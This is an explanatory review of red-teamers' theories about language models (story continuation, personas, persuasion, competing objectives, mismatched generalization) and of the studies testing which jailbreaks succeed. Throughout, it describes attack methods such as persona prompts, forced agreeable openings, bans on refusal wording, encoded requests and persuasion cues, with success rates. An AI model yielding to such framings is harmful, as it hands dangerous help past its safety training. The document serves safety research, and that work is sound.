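# How well red-teamers' theories of language models predict which attacks succeed

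## What red-teamers do and how their theories can be tested

Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose, without malice, to find out how it fails. The term comes from war games, in which a red team plays the enemy and a blue team defends. The term then spread to computer security, and after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, many people began red-teaming language models, the text-generating programs behind chat assistants. Some red-teamers work for the companies that build the models, some are academics, and many do it for fun in their free time. In manual red teaming, the attacker types a message, reads the reply, changes the message and tries again.

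It is hard to know what to change in a prompt, and red-teamers often decide based on a theory of how the model works. One theory is that the model continues whatever story the prompt begins. Others are that it will play any character, or that it gives in to persuasion much as a person would. More technical theories are that the aims of its training conflict, or that its developers never taught it to refuse unusual inputs. Attackers have found working attacks using each of these theories, but that does not settle whether any of them is true. A stricter test is whether someone who holds a theory can predict which attacks will succeed.

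### How a chat model learns to refuse

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every possible next token. In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers run the model over a vast amount of text and adjust its internal numbers, the weights, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. They do this by minimising the average of −log p(next token | preceding tokens), known as cross-entropy. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, describes the trained model as an approximation to how language continues from a given context, and warns against picturing it as a table of stored replies. The objective contains no rule about harm, so if text of a certain kind usually continues with dangerous instructions, the model learns to give those instructions a high probability.

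To produce a reply, software picks a token using those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. Most chat products leave some randomness in the choice, and a setting called temperature controls how much. So the same prompt can get a refusal on one run and an answer on the next.

A model fresh from pretraining continues text but does not reliably do what a user asks, so developers train it further. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, illustrates the usual sequence with InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model. People write a fairly small set of good responses, and the model trains on those. People then compare pairs of responses, and developers train a separate reward model to predict which one a person would prefer. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Safety training is the part of this further training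 that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests.

Safety training changes the same weights that hold a model's knowledge and skills, so Lin counts the idea that it is a filter added to an otherwise unrestricted model among the six misconceptions. Actual filters sit outside the model, in the product around it. Lin's example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. Its makers trained some of its political censorship into the weights, and the official app added filters that cut off or overwrote replies on sensitive topics. Other groups later altered the weights and removed many of the political refusals while keeping most of the model's ability.

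Outsiders testing a closed product cannot see whether a refusal came from the model's training or from a separate filter. A red-teamer's theory about "the model" may apply to only one of these.

### Jailbreaks, judges and success rates

In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who writes a prompt that gets a model to do what its safety training taught it to refuse. In prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as an email or a web page, and so diverts it from its user's task. Injection is possible because, as NIST points out, instructions and data reach a language model through the same channel.

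Experiments on jailbreaks start from a list of base requests, which are harmful requests in plain words. The experimenter applies an attack to each one, perhaps by wrapping it in a story, and sends the result to the model. A judge then decides whether the response counts as a success. The judge may be a person, a filter that looks for certain words, or another language model. The attack success rate, or ASR, is

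ASR = base requests on which the judge finds a success ÷ all base requests.

If a story wrapper works on 58 of 200 base requests, its attack success rate (ASR) is 29%. Some experimenters divide by the number of attempts instead, which can give a very different figure for the same attack. Judges also differ, mainly on whether an attack succeeds only when the response carries out the request (harmful compliance) or whenever the response doesn't refuse.

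ASR has become the usual measure in the research literature. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who build or reuse collections of attack prompts. Twenty described red teaming as a search through an enormous space of possible prompts, and people with this view stressed ASR and the breadth and variety of the prompts a search covers. Nineteen studied only single messages rather than conversations. The sample is mostly academic (fifteen were PhD students), so it is better evidence about published research than about company practice.

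People who red-team products for a living tend to describe the work differently, as a search for possible failures. NVIDIA's *Defining LLM Red Teaming* states that the goal is not to quantify security, and that a failure counts as a finding even if it happens only once, because it shows that the failure is possible. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) similarly concluded from their work at Microsoft that red teaming is not safety benchmarking. On this view, an attacker needs only one success and has little reason to count the failed attempts. Many of the informal theories grew out of that kind of work, where nobody was recording the figures needed to test them.

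### Twenty-eight attackers, interviewed

*Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023) is the most detailed record of that kind of work. In December 2022 and January 2023, weeks after ChatGPT's release, the researchers interviewed 28 people who attacked language models by hand. PLOS ONE published the peer-reviewed version in 2025.

The researchers first contacted the people who were most active in online discussions and demonstrations of jailbreaking, then asked each interviewee to suggest others. They stopped when new interviews added little to their categories. Their interviewees included research scientists, a penetration tester, an artist, a game designer and someone who handled inventory at a weed farm. Nearly all were men; the researchers approached twelve other people, and four agreed to talk.

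This method works well for collecting ideas but doesn't reliably show how common they are. The interviewees also read one another's work. One estimated that the active scene was perhaps a dozen people on Twitter, who swapped ideas in group chats. When several interviewees give the same explanation for an attack, they may have picked it up from one another.

The researchers used grounded theory, a method in which social scientists derive their categories from the interviews instead of starting with a hypothesis. The interviews were loosely structured, and from the second one on, the researchers made sure to ask for a live demonstration. They collected 1,603 minutes of video. They attached 265 tags to more than 2,000 passages, sorted the tags into 16 groups, and used those groups to explain what red-teaming is, why people do it and how. One of the three people who did the tagging had also been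 interviewed for the study.

Participants disagreed on what to call the activity. "Prompt engineering" was the most common answer, with six votes, and one participant each suggested scrying, alchemy and spellcasting. Inie and colleagues settled on "red teaming" and gave it five characteristics: it is limit-seeking, non-malicious and manual, it is a team effort, and it takes an "alchemist mindset".

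They use "alchemist mindset" to mean a willingness to give up on explaining the model and just try things. One participant compared the work to "hacking at something with a machete". Another, who liked to call prompts spells and models demons, rejected the word "toolbox" because people know what a tool does. He preferred a pile of powders and potions with unknown contents, and thought this attitude kept him honest about how little he understood. Some of the most active attackers of the period therefore claimed to have no theory at all. Others were more confident. One said much of the skill lay in "snap judgments about what techniques will work", which is a claim to be able to predict what works.

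The researchers also sorted participants' metaphors for the model into eight types. The most common type described the model as a fortress, with walls to get around and guards to bypass. The second most common described it as an object in space, which the attacker pushes in some direction or backs into a corner. A rarer type described it as a deity. One participant spoke of "invoking" GPT-3, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT, and another spoke of people borrowing patterns from religious services.

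These pictures suggest different attacks. A red-teamer who pictures the model as a fortress looks for a gap, while one who pictures it as an object to be pushed expects steady pressure to work. The fortress picture also suggests a filter bolted onto the model, which is the idea Lin warns against. One interviewee began to describe an ethics layer on top of the model, then corrected himself and said that its makers had "baked" the ethics in.

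From the passages on method, Inie and colleagues drew up 12 strategies covering 35 techniques, in five categories.

| Category | Strategies | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Code and encode; prompt injection; stylizing | Writes in code or an encoding, adds commands meant to override earlier instructions, or adjusts tone and wording |
| Rhetoric | Persuasion and manipulation; Socratic questioning | Uses moves that work on people, such as distraction or asking for slightly more each turn, or alludes to a social group to draw out bias |
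| Possible worlds | Emulations; world building | Describes an imaginary computer, or a world in which the forbidden act is acceptable |
| Fictionalizing | Switching genres; re-storying; roleplaying | Asks for a poem, a game or a forum post, redirects a story already under way, or sets up a persona (a character for the model to adopt) |
| Stratagems | Scattershot; meta-prompting | Regenerates the response, starts a new session or raises the temperature, or asks the model for help with the attack |

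The table uses "prompt injection" more broadly than the definition above, to include override commands that users type themselves. More importantly, it sorts attacks by what the attacker does, and several rows include no explanation of why the attack works. Scattershot hardly needs one, because the attacker just asks again and hopes for a different response.

The participants knew that their successes did not last. Inie and colleagues call the prompts "fragile", because developers kept updating the models and a prompt that worked one day might fail the next. Participants saw attacks stop working from week to week during the interview period. One was surprised that the classic form of prompt injection seemed to do nothing against a model from Anthropic, and wondered whether it had worked only from early to late 2022. The researchers add that particular techniques go out of date sooner than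 the broader strategies behind them, and that many of the techniques they observed had stopped working on popular models by the time they published. Developers have since replaced those models several times. The study is now out of date as a record of which attacks work, but it remains much more useful as a record of how attackers think, and later classifications of jailbreaks overlap heavily with its categories.

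Inie and colleagues did not try to measure which strategies work. Their stated aim was neither statistical prediction nor hypothesis testing, and they mostly avoid giving the number of participants who held a view. They consider a method used by one person just as worth recording as a method used by everyone. Success rates could not have been calculated from their data anyway, because that requires a count of failed attempts, and most participants kept no organised record of their prompts or the model's replies, though several thought they should.

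### Folk theories

The participants' explanations of why their attacks worked fit the concept of a folk theory from research on social media. A folk theory is an informal account of how a system works that people use to decide what to try next. For *How People Form Folk Theories of Social Media Feeds* (2018), DeVito, Birnholtz and colleagues interviewed 28 users of Facebook, Twitter and Instagram about who gets to see their posts. They point out that people hold such theories more because they are useful than because they are provably correct, so a theory that helps someone reach a goal is good enough for that person. Drawing on cognitive science, they add that folk theories are often fragmentary and that one person can hold several that are inconsistent with each other.

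One red-teamer interviewed by Inie and colleagues gave a typical example. He wrote his prompts in careful, formal English, on the theory that bad questions online tend to get bad answers. This theory offers a causal explanation and a practical rule. The explanation may well be true, but he could use the rule without ever finding out.

Lin stresses that "folk" describes a kind of explanation and is not a judgment of the speaker's expertise, and that researchers hold folk theories alongside technical ones. He also describes how a careful idea can become a folk theory when people detach it from the claim it was first meant to support and reuse it as a general account.

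That risk applies to two of the most popular theories of jailbreaking, which began in an academic paper. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) hypothesized that safety training fails through "competing objectives", when an attack sets the aim of refusing harm against other trained aims, and through "mismatched generalization", when an input lies outside what safety training covered but within what the model understands. They ran experiments on both hypotheses, and others later adopted the terms. NIST uses the pair to sort manual jailbreaks, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) makes them two of its four groups of attacks, and *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) takes them as its framework. This shows that people find the terms useful for sorting attacks, but not that the terms help anyone predict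 results.

### Five kinds of prediction

Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this sort on feed-ranking algorithms in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*. They note that researchers who collect folk theories are mostly uninterested in whether the theories are correct. In the experiment, 1,250 people each saw a feed of political posts ranked by one of 25 algorithms, with no explanation of how it worked, and then predicted which of two new posts the same algorithm would rank higher.

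People did best when the algorithm followed a single, familiar concept that they would apply in the same way themselves. When any of these conditions failed, their accuracy fell to near chance. Complexity alone didn't prevent accurate prediction, since people could predict even some algorithms built on language models. A red-teamer might therefore predict a model well without knowing its weights, if a description such as "it continues the story" or "it gives in to persuasion" is close to what the model does.

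For jailbreaks, predictions can ask more or less of a theory. The five below run roughly from easy to hard.

1. **Explaining a known success.** The attacker already has the result and needs only a reason for it. Take a well-known attack that asked the model to play a late grandmother who told bedtime stories about her factory job. Inie and colleagues list it under distraction, a form of persuasion. It would sit just as comfortably under roleplay or storytelling. A theory that can explain this case has passed a very weak test, because its rivals can explain it too.

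2. **Producing a new attack that works.** Here the theory can let its owner down, since the model may refuse. It is also all that a red-teamer needs in order to do the job. But an attacker who succeeds on the thirtieth try may owe more to the thirty tries than to the theory. A fair test gives someone without the theory the same number of attempts and counts the failures on both sides.

3. **Saying which of two attacks will do better.** The attacker commits to an answer before anyone runs the attacks, and both then face the same model, base requests and judge. Coin-flipping gets half of these right, so there is a clear score to beat. This is close to the task that Popowski and colleagues set, and to the "snap judgments" that the confident interviewee believed he could make.

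4. **Saying which part of a prompt can be removed without loss.** Long jailbreak prompts often combine a persona, a story, an appeal to urgency and instructions about format. A theory that credits the persona implies that the prompt will keep its success rate without the story, and lose much of it without the persona. An experimenter can check this by deleting parts. Four parts, each present or absent, make 16 versions of the prompt, and a theory that names the working part should say in advance how those versions will rank.

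5. **Saying in advance where an attack will fail.** The failure might come with certain base requests, with another company's model, or after the next round of safety training. This is the hardest because the theory has to rule something out. One of the interviewees did try it: he expected attacks that exploit real ambiguity about what is appropriate to outlive the ones that simply order the model to drop its instructions. Another, asked whether any model could be made to misbehave, could not remember a time when his team had not succeeded. That may have been perfectly accurate, but it gives no hint of which attack will fail, or where.

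## The theory that the model follows a story, a character or a persuasive speaker

Many red-teamers reason from how models are pretrained. A model learns by predicting text that people wrote, so someone with a good sense of how such text continues might be able to guess what the model will do. This reasoning can support the theories about stories, characters and persuasion. A single prompt can draw on all three, but the theories predict different results.

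### Carrying on the story

*Simulators* (janus, 2022) gives an early and detailed version of the narrative theory. janus, a pseudonymous writer then at the AI company Conjecture, compared models like GPT-3, which were trained mainly to predict text, to the laws of physics. Physical laws govern what happens next whether a scene contains rocks or people with plans, and the model similarly continues whatever the prompt describes. If the prompt describes a smuggler, the output will contain a smuggler's plans. The goal belongs to the smuggler and not to the network, which would produce the smuggler's enemy just as readily. These characters can vanish when the scene changes, and others can take their place.

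On this view, a refusal is what usually comes next in a text where a careful assistant answers a stranger. An attacker should therefore change the text until something else is likely to come next. Some of the people Inie and colleagues interviewed did this by redirecting a story already under way. The interviewee who wrote in formal English, reasoning that bad questions online get bad answers, relied on much the same idea.

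The theory makes testable predictions. The text around a request should affect the response even when nobody in the text takes on a new role, so the same question should get different results in a forum thread and in a school worksheet. Earlier text should also affect what follows, so a reply that opens by agreeing should go on to comply, and a conversation with three refusals should tend towards a fourth. That is a reason to start a new session instead of arguing. The clearest evidence against the theory would be a model that breaks off a text when the continuation is obvious.

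*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a paper by three Anthropic researchers, describes evidence on both sides from Claude, the company's family of models. A chat product wraps each message in formatting that shows who is speaking. When the researchers left out this formatting and gave Claude Opus 4.6 a bare request for a poem about cats, the model continued the request as if it were part of a data file. It wrote the rest of the file instead of a poem, as janus would expect.

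They also gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the opening of a numbered list of instructions for making a biological weapon, again without the formatting. The model changed the subject every time instead of writing the next instruction, which was the obvious continuation. In another test, they wrote messages in which a user tosses a coin to choose between two tasks, and stopped the text just before the result. In one version, heads led to a harmless probability puzzle and tails to a request for help with a mass poisoning. Sonnet 4.5 continued with heads 88% of the time and with tails 1% of the time, even though it was continuing the user's message, not the assistant's. Across 50 versions, the finished model leaned systematically towards the more agreeable task, while the pretrained model it was built from usually gave each side about 50%.

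So the narrative theory fits a model that has only been pretrained better than it fits the chat models that red-teamers usually attack. In Claude, at least, training after pretraining has changed what the model writes even in text where no assistant is speaking. But the evidence comes from a few demonstrations on one company's models, and none of them measures how often a story gets an attacker past a refusal.

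### Playing a character

Marks and colleagues favour a theory about characters, which they call the persona selection model. They credit the idea to janus, to Murray Shanahan and colleagues' 2023 work on role play, and to several others. They argue that pretraining teaches a model to produce a huge range of characters, that later training refines one of them, the Assistant, and that the user of a chat product is mostly talking to that character.

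The details matter for jailbreaks. Marks and colleagues treat each training example as evidence about who the Assistant is. An example raises the probability of the versions of the Assistant who would have given that response and lowers the probability of the others. A spread of possible Assistants remains at the end, and the prompt narrows it further. For a prompt x and possible characters c, their idea amounts to a weighted average:

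P(comply | x) = Σ P(c | x) × P(comply | c, x), summed over every character c.

An attack can make the model more likely to comply just by shifting probability towards characters who would have complied anyway, without making any character less scrupulous. Marks and colleagues explain one well-known type of jailbreak this way. The attacker fills a prompt with examples of an assistant answering harmful questions, which are strong evidence that this assistant answers everything.

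One variant of this theory is the "Waluigi effect", which the writer Cleo Nardo described in 2023 and named after Luigi's wicked counterpart in Nintendo's games. Nardo argued that training a model to play a well-behaved character makes the opposite character easier to bring out, because a full description of the good character needs only one reversal to describe its opposite, and because fiction has many villains who pose as friends. Nardo also expected the change to be mostly from good to bad, since villains often pretend to be good but good characters seldom pretend to be villains.

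If the persona theory is right, a persona alone should make an attack much more likely to succeed, without any story or pleading. The choice of character should matter, with a wicked character working better than a merely strange one. The effect should also last into later messages, until something in the conversation points to a different character. It would count against the theory if a persona prompt worked just as well without the persona, or if a saintly persona worked as well as a criminal one.

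### What happens when a model gets a persona

Rusheb Shah and colleagues published a set of persona jailbreaks in 2023 under the name persona modulation. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, tested 1,100 pairs of a persona and a harmful question from this set on three open-weight models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B). Depending on the model, 65.3% to 88.5% of responses were harmful with the persona, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% with the question alone. Another language model classified the responses, and its labels matched a human's on 91.6% of a sample of 200.

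The difference is huge, but it's weaker evidence for the theory than its size suggests. The control was the question alone, while the persona prompts added a character, values that favour the request and a good deal of extra text, all at once. One persona, for example, is an extremist who promotes violence. Shah's set also includes only personas that seemed likely to comply. A tighter control would keep the length and subject the same and change only who is speaking.

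Lu and colleagues have better evidence from inside the models. They had each of three models answer the same 240 questions in 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and averaged the model's internal activity over its responses in each role. Each average is a point in a space of many dimensions, and the points differed most along a line from fantastical characters to professional ones. The ordinary Assistant was close to the professional end. The line looked very similar in all three models. The researchers defined the "Assistant Axis" as the direction from the average role to the ordinary Assistant.

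They could then interfere with the supposed cause directly. When they pushed a model's activity towards the Assistant end during a persona jailbreak, harmful responses became significantly less common. Mostly the model still took up the question but gave a harmless answer to it. Pushing the other way made harmful responses slightly more common. A gentler method, which they call activation capping, acts only when the model has strayed:

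h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the activity at one layer of the network, v is the Assistant direction, and ⟨h, v⟩ measures how far along that direction the activity lies. If ⟨h, v⟩ falls below a threshold τ, the formula adds back the shortfall. Otherwise it leaves h unchanged. Lu and colleagues applied the cap to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. Harmful responses fell by nearly 60%, with no loss of performance on tests of mathematics, general knowledge, instruction following and emotional intelligence.

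This is good support for the persona theory, because the experimenters kept the prompt the same and changed only the supposed cause. It also suggests a limit, since cutting rates of 65% to 88% by 60% leaves roughly 26% to 35%, still many times the rate for the bare questions. The rest may come from other aspects of character, which a single axis can't capture, or the persona prompts may also work in some other way.

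To test whether a persona lasts, Lu and colleagues prepared 2,750 opening exchanges, in which a model took on one of the 275 roles and answered an unrelated question. They followed each with 440 harmful questions. Models gave harmful answers more often when the opening reply lay further from the Assistant end, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. Distance from the Assistant end therefore explains 15% to 27% of the variation, which makes it only a moderate predictor. The character also mattered, because the demon led to more harmful answers than the angel even though the two lay about equally far from the Assistant end. The persona theory predicts this difference, unlike the looser idea that any strange role disrupts a model's usual behavior.

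A persona seems to persist only weakly over a longer conversation. Lu and colleagues ran conversations of up to 15 turns in which another AI played the user. The content of the latest user message predicted the next reply's position on the axis fairly well (R² between 0.53 and 0.77), but it was a poor predictor of how far that reply would move from the one before (R² of 0.10). The researchers conclude that the latest message matters more than the model's previous position. This seems closer to janus's account, in which characters vanish with the scene, than to Nardo's, in which a villain stays a villain. But these conversations were about coding, writing, emotional problems and philosophy, and no one was attacking the model. A persona may last longer when the prompt keeps referring to it.

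All three models have newer successors, so the success rates are out of date. The axis may be more durable, since Lu and colleagues found it in models from three companies and in versions that had only been pretrained.

### Persuading a model

The persuasion theory draws on lists of techniques from social science. Zeng and colleagues (2024) listed forty techniques in thirteen strategies, which *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) condenses into six categories. Zeng's team also built a tool that writes persuasive prompts automatically, and Inie and colleagues report that it outperformed algorithm-based jailbreak methods. Persuasive prompts can therefore work well, but persuasion may not be the reason, because a fluent, persuasive prompt differs from an algorithm's output in many other ways.

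One of the six categories that Giarrusso and colleagues list is repeating the same instruction until the model complies. If this counts as persuasion, successes that might be due entirely to the number of attempts can count as evidence for the theory.

Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) ran a stricter test in *Call Me A Jerk*, using the seven principles of influence developed by the psychologist Robert Cialdini, a co-author. They proposed that mentioning an expert should make compliant words more probable, because human writing contains many passages in which someone cites an expert and someone else then goes along. On this account, persuasion is a special case of the narrative theory, with the added claim that the changes to the text that matter are the ones that would persuade a person.

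The researchers wrote their prompts in pairs of similar length, tone and context, and removed or weakened the persuasive cue in one prompt of each pair, the control. To test authority, the user said that either a famous AI developer or a man who knew nothing about AI had promised that the model would help. They asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, either to insult the user or to explain how to make lidocaine, an anaesthetic. They ran 1,000 conversations for every combination, 28,000 in total. The model complied in 33.3% of the control conversations and 72.0% of the persuasive ones.

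The group now calls that study preliminary. The larger follow-up, *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026), tested Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, all of which reason in writing before they answer. The requests concerned six regulated substances. Across 126,000 conversations, persuasion raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%. Compliance rose for every principle on every model, and 19 of the 21 increases were statistically significant.

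The table gives compliance rates for the lidocaine request in the first study and for all six substances together in the second.

| Principle | 2025 control | 2025 persuasion | 2026 control | 2026 persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 4.7% | 95.2% | 25% | 35% |
| Commitment | 0.7% | 100.0% | 47% | 83% |
| Liking | 99.9% | 99.6% | 19% | 26% |
| Reciprocity | 85.4% | 92.3% | 24% | 31% |
| Scarcity | 47.9% | 77.0% | 54% | 63% |
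| Social proof | 1.0% | 17.5% | 57% | 76% |
| Unity | 29.6% | 54.2% | 23% | 45% |

These are the best-controlled experiments on any of the three theories, and they are strong evidence that persuasive cues have some effect. The effect was 39 percentage points in the first study but only 16 on the newer models. Meincke and colleagues attribute the drop partly to the models and partly to the first study's easier request, the insult. Some of the newer models also detected the persuasion, and one wrote in its reasoning that the user was trying to butter it up. All three newer models were among the smaller ones their makers offered, and those companies have since released later generations.

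The 16-point figure also applies only to borderline requests. After a pilot, the researchers kept only substances for which the models neither always refused nor always complied. This was sensible, because a compliance rate that starts at 0% or 100% may not move at all. The 2025 team had run into this problem in a small trial on the larger GPT-4o, where persuasion helped in only about half of the cases. But this selection means that the later experiment can't show how persuasion affects requests that a model always refuses.

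Details that the researchers meant to be neutral, such as the scene in which the question comes up, apparently affected compliance more than the persuasion cues they were testing. In 2025 the controls all asked for the same drug, but compliance ranged from 0.7% to 99.9% depending on the wording around the request. In 2026 compliance with the controls ranged from 19% to 57%, a spread more than twice the average effect of persuasion.

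In the example that Meincke and colleagues give, the control for commitment is the question alone. If all the commitment controls took that form, then asking plainly worked 47% of the time, and the persuasive prompts for authority, liking, reciprocity and unity all worked less often. Each of them still beat its own matched control, so the cue did help. But an attacker's alternative to a persuasive prompt is often just to ask, and in four of the seven cases that might have been the better choice.

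Commitment had the largest effect but the weakest control. In the persuasive version, the model first answers an easier question about a related substance, while the control has no earlier exchange. The effect could reflect people's tendency to stay consistent with what they have already agreed to. But the narrative theory predicts the same result, because a text in which an assistant has just answered one chemistry question tends to continue with another answer. A control with an earlier exchange on an unrelated subject would help separate the two explanations. The other six principles average a lift of about 12 points.

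These results give a red-teamer little help in choosing between two principles. Authority raised compliance with the lidocaine request by 90 percentage points in the 2025 paper and by 10 in the 2026 paper. When Meincke and colleagues added three more insults and two more drugs to the first study, commitment remained the most reliable principle, but the order of the others changed from request to request. Both papers warn against reading the results as a ranking.

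Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Text*, offer a more general account, which covers any framing of a request and not only persuasive ones. They borrow it from research on how people respond to the same fact in different words, such as "90% survival" and "10% mortality". In their model, a request has benefits r and penalties b, each a list of considerations, and the framing F sets the weights ω(F). The model complies if

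ω(F)ᵀ(r − b) > U,

where U is a threshold that the model has learned. A new framing leaves the benefits and penalties alone but changes how much each one counts, and so it can turn a refusal into compliance. This would accommodate the large differences between the controls. It would accommodate nearly anything else as well, since the weights are free to take whatever values fit. Farzam and colleagues use the formula to motivate a jailbreak detector, and they assume it instead of testing it.

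### Tone of voice

If models respond to social cues, an attacker might succeed by changing only the tone of a request. Panda and Rai (2025), in *Say It Differently*, rewrote 512 harmful prompts from three public collections in eleven styles, including fearful, curious, flattering and threatening. They made one set of rewrites from fixed templates and had GPT-4.1 write a more natural set. They tested all the prompts on 16 models, including several sizes of Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, GPT-4o mini and Grok 4. They report that style raised the attack success rate by up to 57 percentage points. For Llama 3.3 70B, the rate on the base requests from one collection, HarmBench, rose from 10.5% with the plain wording to 63.0% with the natural rewrites.

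Their figures for single styles look quite different. Averaged over the 16 models, the plain HarmBench requests succeeded about 10% of the time. Of the eleven styles, only curious (13.8%), fearful (13.2%) and compassionate (12.2%) had higher success rates. On another collection, JailbreakHub, the plain wording succeeded about 32% of the time and no single style reached 13%.

Panda and Rai appear to have calculated the headline rates by counting a request as a success when any of its eleven styled versions worked, which would make the two sets of figures consistent. If so, the plain request got one try and the styled versions got eleven. A fair control would have given the plain request ten more tries, perhaps in neutral paraphrases. Without that control, the 57 points could come from tone or from the extra attempts.

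Panda and Rai also had GPT-4.1 rewrite prompts in a neutral style before passing them to the target model. Success rates fell sharply, which they take as evidence that style had made the attacks succeed. On JailbreakHub, however, the neutral rewrites succeeded only about 6% of the time, compared with 32% for the original plain wording, so GPT-4.1 must have removed something besides tone.

The comparison between one style and another is fairer, because each got the same number of attempts, and it gives the persuasion theory partial support. Fear, curiosity and kindness did better than threats and scolding, as one might expect with people. But desperate pleading, which people often use on each other, succeeded on only 4.7% of the HarmBench requests, and flattery on 7.3%. Flattery was also among the weakest approaches in the Meincke experiment of 2026. Most of the 16 models now have successors,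 so even this ranking of styles may be out of date.

### Treating the model as a person

One objection to all of these theories is that they attribute human traits, such as wishes or a weakness for flattery, to a program that computes probabilities for tokens. In 2023, Shanahan and colleagues proposed avoiding this problem by describing chatbots as playing roles. They argued that people can use everyday psychological words for what a chatbot does, as long as they apply those words to the character it plays and don't credit the network with human traits it lacks.

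Marks and colleagues also distinguish the Assistant from the network that produces its lines. A theatregoer can use what Hamlet wants to guess what he will do next, without believing that the script wants anything. janus goes further and sees no need to assume a player behind the role. Meincke, one of the persuasion researchers, similarly told Knowledge at Wharton, for *How Basic Persuasion Can Bypass AI Safeguards*, that models obviously have no lived experience. The team's proposed mechanism requires only patterns in text.

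This answers the philosophical complaint, but whether a model behaves as a person would is still a factual question, and the answer varies. The persuasion effects measured in GPT-4o mini in 2025 were about ten times as large as those social scientists usually find in people, so the model was far more pliable than a typical human subject.

Attacks that aren't recognisable as language are harder for these theories to explain. In 2023 Zou and colleagues used the weights of open models to search for text strings that would make the models comply with harmful requests, and the strings they found were close to gibberish. They contained no story, no character and nothing persuasive. Marks and colleagues accept that this seems to conflict with their theory. They reply that the string exploits a fault in the network, which still produces the Assistant but does it badly, as a drunk author might write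 a character inconsistently. They add that Zou's search looked for strings that make the reply open with agreement, after which the most likely continuation is an Assistant who complies.

The reply is plausible, but if persona attacks count as evidence for the theory and gibberish attacks count as faults in the machinery, its proponents need a way to predict which kind an attack will be. The Assistant Axis may provide one. Experimenters could record where a model's activity lies on the axis while it processes a gibberish string. If the activity stays at the Assistant end and the model complies anyway, a change of character can't explain the compliance.

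## The theory that safety training conflicts with other aims or misses unusual inputs

Two other theories, competing objectives and mismatched generalization, are about how developers train a model. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt proposed both in *Jailbroken*.

### Two ways for safety training to fail

A chat model learns to continue text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. These aims are usually compatible, but according to the theory of competing objectives, a prompt can bring them into conflict. One attack that Wei and colleagues designed combines a harmful request with an instruction to begin the reply with a phrase of cheerful agreement. They think the model writes the phrase because the instruction is harmless in itself and training penalises refusing harmless instructions. In their view, the model then answers the request because a refusal hardly ever follows a cheerful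 agreement in pretraining text.

The second step repeats the narrative theory. The first step adds an explanation of why the model would write the agreeable phrase at all. Another of their attacks relies more on instruction-following: it forbids the wording that models normally use to refuse. This makes the model more likely to start answering, and once it has started, it tends to continue.

Mismatched generalization arises because pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does. A large model sees enough of a common computer encoding of text during pretraining to learn to read it and follow instructions written in it. The examples in safety training are probably in ordinary language, so the model may answer a harmful request in the encoding because it was never trained to refuse one in that form. Wei and colleagues expected the same result from ciphers, sensitive words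 split into pieces, unusual output formats and several unrelated requests in a row.

### Attacks built from the two theories

The researchers used the two theories to design attacks. They tested 30 methods on GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo, in the versions available in spring 2023. The methods included a control that sent the request unchanged and four popular attacks from a jailbreak-sharing website. The base requests were 32 examples from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own red-teaming, so the companies had had a chance to train against them. The researchers read every response themselves and marked it as a refusal, a harmful answer on the right topic, or unclear.

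The table gives the share of the 32 requests that got a harmful answer.

| Attack | Theory behind it | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | Control | 3% | 0% |
| Agreeable opening phrase | Competing objectives | 22% | 0% |
| Neutral greeting as the opening phrase | Control | 6% | 0% |
| Ban on refusal wording | Competing objectives | 25% | 16% |
| The same rules, inverted | Control | 0% | 0% |
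| Encoded request and encoded reply | Mismatched generalization | 34% | 38% |
| Encoded request only | Part of the attack above | 9% | 0% |
| Encoded reply only | Part of the attack above | 6% | 3% |
| Opening phrase, ban and encoding together | Both | 56% | 66% |
| The same, with added demands on style, source and format | Both | 94% | 81% |
| Best popular attack (role play) | Competing objectives, in the researchers' reading | 75% | 0% |

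The controls are the best part of the experiment because they show that the theory identified the part of each prompt that mattered. On GPT-4, telling the model to open with cheerful agreement succeeded on seven requests, but telling it to open with a neutral greeting succeeded on only two, so most of the effect came from the agreement. The inverted rules never worked, so a long list of rules was not enough to distract the model.

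The encoding attack fits its theory less well. If the attack works because safety training never covered encoded requests, encoding the request should account for most of its success. On its own, that step succeeded on three of 32 requests on GPT-4 and none on Claude. Wei and colleagues conclude that encoding the request matters more than encoding the reply, but the difference on GPT-4 is one request, and on Claude encoding the reply succeeded more often. The figures do show that the attack needs both parts. The researchers suggest that the beginning of a reply guides whether the model refuses, and that encoding the reply interferes with this. If so, their main example of mismatched generalization also depends on how the reply starts, much like the cheerful phrase.

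Combining attacks helped a great deal. On Claude, the opening phrase alone succeeded on no requests, the ban on 5 and the encoding on 12, so separately they could have covered at most 17. The combined prompt succeeded on 21, including at least 4 on which none of the three succeeded alone. This comparison does not establish the same for GPT-4, where the separate successes add up to 26 and the combined prompt succeeded on 18.

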